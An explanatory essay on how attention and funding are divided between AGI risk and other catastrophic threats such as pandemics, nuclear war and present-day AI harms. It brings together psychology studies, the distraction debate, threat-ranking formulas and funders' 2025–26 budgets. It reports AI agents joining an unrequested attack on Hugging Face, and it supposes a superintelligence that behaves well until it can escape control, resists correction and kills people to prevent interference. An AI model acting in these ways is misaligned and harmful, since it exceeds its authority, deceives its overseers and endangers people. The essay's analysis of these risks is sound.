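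### No past disaster to point to

The philosopher Huw Price notes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that people learn to handle familiar dangers by trial and error and turn the lessons into routines, such as a pilot's checklist or the sorting of patients in an emergency room. No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so institutions have no record of one from which to develop similar routines.

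Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, and have no precedent for extinction in their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team tested such messages on the public, but its members work for advocacy and communications groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work.

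A past disaster doesn't guarantee attention either. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemics, where evidence of the risk could hardly be stronger. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed.

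Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found this pattern in American elections in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). The president's party gained votes in counties that received disaster relief, but none from spending that would have reduced the damage. If natural disasters get so little preparation despite their many precedents, the novelty of AGI can explain only part of its low priority.

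### Is there a finite pool of worry?

AGI risk may also lose attention because other dangers are already visible. When leading AI scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that dangerous climate change had very likely begun. Their argument was about ranking, but the same events could also draw attention away from AGI without anyone arguing that they should.

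In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry only so much, so more fear of one hazard leaves less for others. Her evidence included a study of Argentine farmers, who became less worried about politics as they became more worried about the climate. If the idea is right, a war should make people worry less about AGI.

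The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large test of whether a new danger reduces concern about an existing one, though the existing danger was climate change, not AI. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen after the pandemic began.

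Sisco, Weber and colleagues measured worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). On Twitter, people wrote less about climate change as they wrote more about COVID-19. In surveys, however, people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen had found a similar shift in attention in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010). When unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched Google more for "unemployment" and less for "global warming".

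People can therefore stop talking about a danger while still fearing it. By 2020, climate change was a familiar cause with established organisations and years of news coverage, so worry about AGI may be less durable. But these studies give no reason to assume that fewer headlines about AGI mean less concern.

### The break-ins and the resignation

Two events in 2026 complicate the idea that real events draw attention away from speculation about AGI. AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) that nearly 700 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit the AI company Anthropic in September and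 warned that AI could kill all humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the break-ins produced "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation and predictions received. They attribute this to hacks being in the news every day, the break-ins doing no known harm to ordinary people, and extinction being a visceral subject. They also think many people were shocked to learn that executives who saw a high chance of doom were still racing to build superintelligence.

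News reports confirm both events, but the difference of "orders of magnitude" in attention is Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate. If they are at least right that the prediction of a future catastrophe drew more attention than a real break-in by AI agents, that is some evidence against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction messages fail. The evidence is limited, because their claim was about lasting mobilisation and this was a few weeks of headlines.

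The break-ins may also have helped Coxon's warning get attention. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "tinderbox" of AI safety researchers who were frustrated that the attacks had not reached the public and were eager to speak to journalists once there was a newsworthy event. Coxon's warning did not stop officials from pursuing the break-in. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI the same week (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026).

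### Agencies built for older hazards

Governments have nuclear inspectorates, disease control centres and air accident investigators. A reactor inspector has a budget, a legal mandate and a minister who will answer for any failure. Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show why this matters. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that a cold night could damage the rubber seals in the rockets. The institutions failed, but it was clear who had been responsible for heeding the warning. Price wrote in 2024 that AI did not yet have such institutions, so responsibility fell on a much wider group, including scientific journals.

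Some governments have since set up institutions for AI risk, and the older hazards have shaped how they work. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which police forces and ministries already dealt with. The new name changed how ministers presented the institute more than it changed its work on systems that might escape human control. That work continued, and in July 2025 the institute launched an international fund for research on the subject.

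Experts can also neglect a danger they have the skills to study. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that cybersecurity professionals are equipped to study whether swarms of AI agents could disable the whole internet, but are not used to modelling catastrophes and do not seem to find the question worth thinking about. These cases make it plausible that existing agencies favour dangers they already know how to handle. They do not show how much attention AGI loses as a result, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done had they designed their agencies from scratch.

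### Who gains from the change of subject?

Companies and politicians have interests both in drawing attention to AGI and in diverting it. On one account, commercial interests draw attention towards AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that AI firms' constant promises of imminent AGI skew debates about how AI affects society. *Deep Hype* argues that the same promises help technology leaders attract investment and influence, while concerns such as biased algorithms and lost jobs are neglected.

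Commercial interests can also draw attention away from AGI risk. A company that wants to sell its next model has a reason to play down the chance that the model could escape control. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually minimised the risks of their products. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained to the US financial regulator that company agreements restricted them from warning officials about safety. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

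The two accounts are compatible if companies like talk of AGI's power but dislike binding rules about its dangers. They also show why a speaker's motives are a poor guide to the size of a risk. Price warns that people whose interests are at stake often attack the messenger, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. By the same principle, both critics and defenders of extinction warnings have to be answered on their arguments, whoever employs them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the best-known critics, is a vice president at Google, and Risto Uuk, who helped to write a defence of the warnings, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue.

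### The charge that AGI distracts from present harms

Many critics say that AGI has received too much attention, at the expense of harms that people suffer now. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt this charge from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
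   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislation at possible future developments.
2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk from AI distracts from dealing with those harms.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also argued that this image lets a small, similar group of executives and technologists lead the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told *Nature* that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

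Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the clearest reason to expect a trade-off. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. Rules can also conflict. Limits on publishing the inner workings of AI models might help stop a rogue system from spreading, but could make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models or for small firms to compete with large ones. Richards and colleagues also say that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They object to ranking the risk alongside those dangers, though they do not want research on it to stop.

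In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch accept that work on present and future risks could support each other in theory. They think this co-operation breaks down when people count the value of all future generations. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by trillions of possible future lives gives a number larger than any present injustice can match, so concern about extinction is bound to override concern about present harms. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it doesn't threaten today's profits. Their business is safe if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if humanity goes extinct.

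The subtitle of Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, says in a university account of the work that computer scientists are often poor judges of technology's effects on society, because they concentrate on its mechanisms and are overwhelmed by its success. This criticism has some force against confident forecasts of AI takeover, but less against claims about whether engineers can control a particular machine, since that depends on its mechanisms.

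### Do the premises hold?

Swoboda and colleagues found most of the first premise unsupported. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have long been prominent in policy for other industries, and many academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement. Companies do respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake, as Google did when it suspended its Gemini image generator for producing historically inaccurate pictures.

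Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed others on deepfakes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, though they may have done more without that talk.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a broad interest in AI risk may help both causes, but they accept some trade-offs. For example, an engineer who wants to reduce bias might spend months cleaning a model's training data, and someone worried about loss of control might think this work does nothing to prevent it.

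Richards and colleagues argue that attention is finite, which is hard to deny for a parliament with a full timetable. But a law on extinction and a law on surveillance can each crowd out the other, and the limit on attention doesn't determine which should give way. They settle it by judging extinction from rogue AI extremely unlikely. Their argument depends mostly on that judgement, and anyone who thinks the chance is 5% will not consider attention to extinction a distraction.

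Müller and Spielkamp's objection applies to people who let trillions of unborn lives decide the matter, not to someone worried about the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Price bases his case mainly on those living people, and he also recommends that one community study present and future risks together. Brauner and Chan, who take the doomsday risks seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), likewise want people to keep talking about present harms.

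### What readers of frightening headlines think

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

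They assigned one group to read five headlines, each with an opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. People then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

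The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
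| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Across the groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Those who read the headlines about existential risk came to think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in most comparisons their concern about immediate harms stayed level or rose. In May, however, that concern fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June estimate was a small rise, and the uncorrected p-value implies a range from a fall of about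 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect among Americans is unlikely. The June sample included no Britons and cannot rule out a fall confined to Britain.

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiments than the results can support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

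People in these experiments rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a finance minister with a limited budget has to choose between them. The experiments also measured opinions after only a few headlines, and a newsroom or a legislature may respond differently to years of lobbying and coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

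### Newsrooms, legislatures and budgets

The strongest evidence that news stories compete for attention comes from outside AI. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with big news unrelated to the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games. The other news crowded the disaster out of broadcasts, which influenced officials' decisions. In the same way, a war could reduce coverage of AGI, and a dramatic warning about AGI could reduce coverage of a report on biased software.

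It is unclear whether AGI risk has taken attention from other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data in which public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a popular subject. But searches are a rough measure, because interest in everything connected with AI was growing at the time. They also can't show whether editors would have run more stories on bias if the extinction story had never appeared.

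Summits and legislatures provide evidence on both sides. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a few months later a House of Lords committee judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but its concern about distraction lowered the priority given to AGI risk.

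Whether AI safety takes money from other causes depends on whether they draw on the same budget. Müller and Spielkamp object that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety. Little of that would otherwise have gone to organisations that fight algorithmic bias, because those organisations have other donors. The Ford Foundation gave one of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after interest in the risk of extinction from AI had surged. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

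There is less evidence on whether AGI risk takes attention from dangers outside AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private donors to work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. But it decided this after a review of its own nuclear programme, two years before the extinction statement put AI on front pages. Pandemic preparation has gained support from some of the same people who worry about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the extinction argument, credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparation. Effective altruists try to direct money to where they calculate it will do the most good, and Open Philanthropy has funded both causes. The two causes compete directly within such a budget, because money granted for AI safety can't also be spent on vaccines.

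## By what criteria are threats ranked and resources divided?

A foundation that funds both AI safety and vaccines can't divide its budget solely by asking which danger is worse, because an extra million dollars sometimes does more good against the smaller danger. People who make such comparisons consider a danger's probability, severity, irreversibility and nearness, the quality of the evidence for it, and how many people could cause it. They also consider tractability, meaning how far effort reduces the harm, and neglectedness, meaning how little effort the problem now receives.

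### Probability, severity and irreversibility

Rankings by probability depend on the period considered. Nuclear war and pandemics rank above AGI over the next year, but AGI often ranks first over a century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord ranks AI well above other existential risks over the next hundred years.

People also use "risk" to mean different things. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Ranking threats by probability can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected loss. For example, a 10% chance of losing 1 million lives is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, while a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing all 8 billion is a thousand times less likely but is an expected loss of 800,000.

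People who rank threats mainly by severity usually put superintelligence or mirror life first, because either could kill everyone in the worst case. How much this matters depends on whether extinction is far worse than near-extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the larger difference was between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent future generations from existing.

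*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States and found that most did not share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe humanity could recover from. More did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Anyone who holds the majority view has less reason to rank AGI above a nuclear war that could kill billions.

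Irreversibility is a separate criterion from severity, because a disaster can kill millions of people, as COVID-19 did, and countries can still recover. This criterion also ranks AGI and mirror life higher, because nobody could remove a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil, or correct a superintelligence that was able to prevent correction.

Ord gives extra weight to dangers that would arrive without a smaller disaster first, since people would have no earlier mistake to learn from. Nuclear accidents and local epidemics provide such lessons, but it is unclear whether AGI would. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 could count as a warning, but a system planning to escape control might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

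### Nearness, evidence and the number of actors

One criterion is how soon a danger could arrive. Nuclear weapons are the nearest danger on any forecast, because a president could order a strike tonight. AGI is a near danger only to people who expect it within a few years. The argument for putting near dangers first is that people in 2040 can still work on a danger due in 2050, and will know more about it, but it will be too late for them to prevent one that arrived in 2028. Work that takes decades, such as training a new generation of specialists, is an exception because it has to start early even when the danger is far off.

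If threats are ranked by the strength of the evidence, nuclear weapons and pandemics come above AGI because both have killed people on a large scale. Natural dangers are the best documented. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that the data on them are more robust and make extinction extremely unlikely, while the uncertainty about human-made threats is far greater. A funder who supported only well-documented threats would therefore spend a good deal on dangers that are very unlikely to cause extinction, such as asteroids.

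New evidence can still change a funder's priorities. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that the charity's fund for global catastrophic risks gave more than $1 million for work on the risks of the most advanced AI because they were "no longer hypothetical". Its main example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own. This is strong evidence about cyberattacks but weaker evidence about a superintelligence with aims of its own, so it supports some AI grants better than others.

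Ranking threats by how many people could cause a disaster tends to put engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons. Suppose each person or group able to cause one has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With nine such actors, the number of nuclear-armed states, the yearly chance of disaster is about 0.009%. With 10,000, perhaps the number of biologists with the right skills, it is nearly 10%. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, but many more people can run a model once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it.

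The number of actors overlaps with the other criteria. More actors make a disaster more probable, so an analyst who has already counted them in the probability should not count them again. A small number of actors also makes a danger more tractable, because inspectors have fewer places to visit.

### Tractability and neglectedness

Engineered pathogens rank high on tractability because defenders can build specific defenses. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists four: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist contamination, detectors that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Nuclear risk is harder for a charity to reduce because only a few governments control the weapons.

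People disagree about how tractable AGI risk is. No one has a proven way to ensure that a system far cleverer than people pursues the aims they gave it. But some AI researchers argue that this may be a single technical problem with a single solution, which would make it unusually rewarding to work on. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, once doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now reports that better AI models have made safety experiments more practical, and that the main shortages are money and skilled people.

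For years, one of the strongest arguments for prioritizing the risk from AGI was that few resources went to it. Effective altruists used to estimate that the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change, $1 billion to $10 billion on preventing nuclear war, about $1 billion on preventing the worst pandemics, and only tens of millions on the risks from AI. The AI figure is now badly out of date. Also, neglect is a reason to act only if the danger is real, since people ignore some problems because they are trivial.

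### How the three-factor formula works

Effective altruists usually combine these judgements into importance, tractability and neglectedness, and multiply the three:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in spending) × (% increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in spending" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

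For example, suppose solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.05% of it, and the world now spends $20 million a year. A 1% increase then costs $200,000 and saves 50 lives, or one life for every $4,000. If the world spent $200 million and nothing else changed, each life would cost $40,000.

Probability, severity and irreversibility are all part of importance. How soon a threat could arrive can affect any of the three ratios, and how far to trust the answer depends on the quality of the evidence. Two people can use the formula to find which judgement they disagree about, but not to make that judgement.

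### A ranking of threats is not a ranking of where to spend next

For example, three hypothetical threats might have weights of 10, 3 and 0.5, where the weight combines importance and tractability. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of spending on a threat brings the same gain, and that gain is proportional to the threat's weight. The next unit of money spent on a threat is then worth the threat's weight divided by current spending on it.

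A budget does the most good when one more unit of money would do equal good against every threat, since otherwise moving money between threats would do more good. Spending in proportion to the weights achieves this. The first threat has a weight of 10 out of a total of 13.5, so it should receive about 74 units out of 100.

| Threat | Weight | Best division of 100 units | Present spending | Value of the next unit |
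|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 74 | 90 | 0.11 |
| B | 3 | 22 | 8 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

Threat A is the greatest and should get by far the most money in total. But it already has more than its share, so the next unit does over three times as much good if spent on B rather than A. New money should go to B alone until B has 12 units, and then to B and C together. A should get more only after 21.5 new units have gone to B and C.

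The highest-ranked threat is therefore not always the best place to spend next. Someone can believe that AGI is the greatest danger and still have good reason to give the next grant to biosecurity. But this depends on the weights. If A's weight were above about 34, the next unit should go to A despite the 90 already spent, and someone sufficiently alarmed by AGI may think it is that high.

Logarithmic returns are also only an assumption. The first grants in a new field may achieve little until somebody founds an organisation that can use the money. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise the value of the last dollar spent within causes, and sometimes across them, but that many of its best grants came only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped create the recipient. He now wants the staff to give less attention to small trade-offs and more to building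 such organisations.

### The objection to *The Precipice*

Ord uses the same three factors, but some effective altruists object that he focuses mostly on one. He estimates the probability of each existential risk but hardly tries to estimate its tractability. Instead he adopts a principle of proportionality. If the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, the world should divide its resources according to each risk's share of the total risk.

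Ord's critics object that he doesn't prove this principle and that some threats seem clearly more tractable than others. Biologists understand how pandemics spread, and many of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and regulation, but nobody has an equally precise account of how an AI system would escape control. The critics add that Ord recommends several other considerations, such as nearness and lack of warning, without explaining how to combine them. Advocates of nuclear disarmament and of AI safety could therefore each pick the ones that suit their cause.

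The worked example partly addresses this criticism. If returns are logarithmic and all risks are equally tractable, each risk's weight is its share of the total risk, so spending should be proportional to risk. Ord also applies the principle to the world's whole budget. He advises individual donors to move the world towards that division, which can mean funding a smaller risk that receives too little. The critics allow that leaving out tractability may have been reasonable, because it is hard to estimate.

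But the defence fails when there is reason to think that some risks are more tractable than others. If the same effort would remove ten times as large a fraction of one risk as of another, that matters as much as a tenfold difference in probability, so a funder cannot choose between grants using probabilities alone.

### Ranking by stage instead of by technology

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) instead divides the path to extinction into three steps: a disaster's origin, its spread to a global scale, and an endgame in which it reaches everyone or makes recovery impossible. Each step has its own defence. Prevention stops the disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild.

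| Example | Origin | Spread | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Deliberate act by a small group | The infection passes from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Accident | A few decisions launch many weapons | Nuclear winter ruins harvests |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to prevent interference | Harm that its makers did not foresee | One technical advance gives it great power | It deliberately seeks out survivors |

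The probability of extinction from a disaster is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the disaster starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global disaster causes extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving c, g or e halves p.

Cutting c by four percentage points lowers p to 0.06%, while cutting e by the same amount lowers it to 0.02%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times for a given amount of money. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so the money should go to deflecting the asteroid or storing food. In most other cases the easy gains at each stage run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

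This gives a reason to treat AGI differently from other threats. Shelters and stored food could help people through a nuclear winter, and isolated communities might escape a virus, but a hostile superintelligence could anticipate such plans and act against them. If this makes e close to 100% and hard to lower, work on loss of control has to succeed mostly at the earlier stages. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not say how to divide money between AGI and the other threats. It can therefore supplement the three-factor formula but not replace it.

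### Measures that work against several threats

Thinking in stages also draws attention to measures that reduce several risks at once, which a ranking of technologies tends to undervalue. Suppose one programme cuts a 4% risk by a twentieth, and another cuts three separate risks of 3%, 2% and 1% by a twentieth each. The first lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points and the second by about 0.3, even though the second does less against any single danger.

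Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on detecting biological threats and on developing vaccines and treatments faster, which would help whether an outbreak began in nature, in a laboratory accident or with a terrorist who had help from AI. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (October 2026), the government has committed £100 million to the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each providing £100 million in credits for their models.

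General preparation has limits. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) reviewed which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It found none that was resilient against all seven, though Australia did best. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems helped in several scenarios, but many of these advantages conflict. For example, an isolated country may keep out a virus but still depend on trade to recover. The scenarios did not include an AI takeover, against which isolation might offer little protection.

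### Does ranking single events miss gradual damage?

The methods so far compare possible disasters. Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out a slower route to existential catastrophe. She contrasts Ord's definition of such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" with what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

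Her illustration is set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals can break into household devices. None of these harms threatens civilisation alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

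One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim about how fast a crisis can spread, but not her claim that recovery might be impossible, since most economies recovered within a few years.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would only hide it. She proposes a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do to spot threats to the whole banking system. The network would work alongside central control of the most advanced AI development, which she recommends against sudden catastrophes.

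Some of her concern fits into the stage model. If years of distrust and bad government raise each of c, g and e by a fifth, extinction becomes about 73% more likely (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), although no new threat has appeared. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to reduce such risk factors or to work on particular threats.

A list of threats that counts only sudden events will undervalue work on trust, surveillance and economic stability. Kasirzadeh goes further and asks researchers to give gradual collapse as much attention as sudden collapse. Her scenario shows that gradual collapse is conceivable, but giving it equal attention would require some reason to think it is about as likely and as tractable as the sudden kind, and she estimates neither.

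### What advisers and funders chose in 2025 and 2026

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours made the clearest move towards AGI. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI safe. Its criteria were nearness, importance and neglectedness: it thought companies might plausibly build AGI within the next decade, considered the risks significant, and noted that fairly little work had gone into reducing them. A version that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on an effective altruist forum gave a more specific date, 2030.

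A critic on the forum complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler, a staff member, replied that people and organisations trying to do good always have to choose some intermediate goal. Staff also said that being impartial between causes meant promoting the ones they judged most pressing, and that they were open to changing their minds.

Specialising is easier to defend for one adviser than for the whole world. In the worked example, a donor with a single unit should give all of it to threat B, even though the best division of the total includes all three threats. Similarly, 80,000 Hours can concentrate on AGI if too few skilled people work on AGI risk, and this doesn't imply that biosecurity groups should close. The choice becomes doubtful if many other advisers and donors also make it, because the shortage then disappears.

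Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) shows how fast that can happen. These are the sums it has committed:

| Year | AI safety, security and training for the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for more than $1 billion | more than $150 million so far |

Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend.

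The foundation's reasons are mostly about how soon transformative AI might arrive. Many experts now expect it sooner than they did before, and the head of the foundation's AI and biosecurity grants also cites rapid progress in AI coding and AI companies' growing revenue. The foundation also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It says staff time is the main limit on its work, so a good project may go without a grant because nobody is free to assess it.

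Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has kept pace with its AI funding. Both roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity in each year. If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold rise in AI spending between 2024 and 2026 cuts the value of the next dollar spent on AI to a sixth, unless the danger has become more pressing or the work more tractable. Coefficient Giving believes both have happened. An outsider who doubts the forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner has reason to think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

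Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also do not put AGI first in everything. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they have given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. In early 2025 they moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

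Other funders rank the threats differently or avoid ranking them. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years to address the security problems of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together, emphasizing near-term dangers to power grids, water systems and hospitals. That emphasis suits a funder who cares more about solid evidence and practical remedies than about the worst possible outcome.

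The British government has committed £100 million to its biosecurity lab. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) reports that just over £27 million is available for research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. These figures do not prove that ministers fear pathogens more, because a laboratory may cost more than grants to 60 research projects, and the government's AI Security Institute also works on loss of control.

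## Is superintelligence a minor worry if dangerous weapons already exist?

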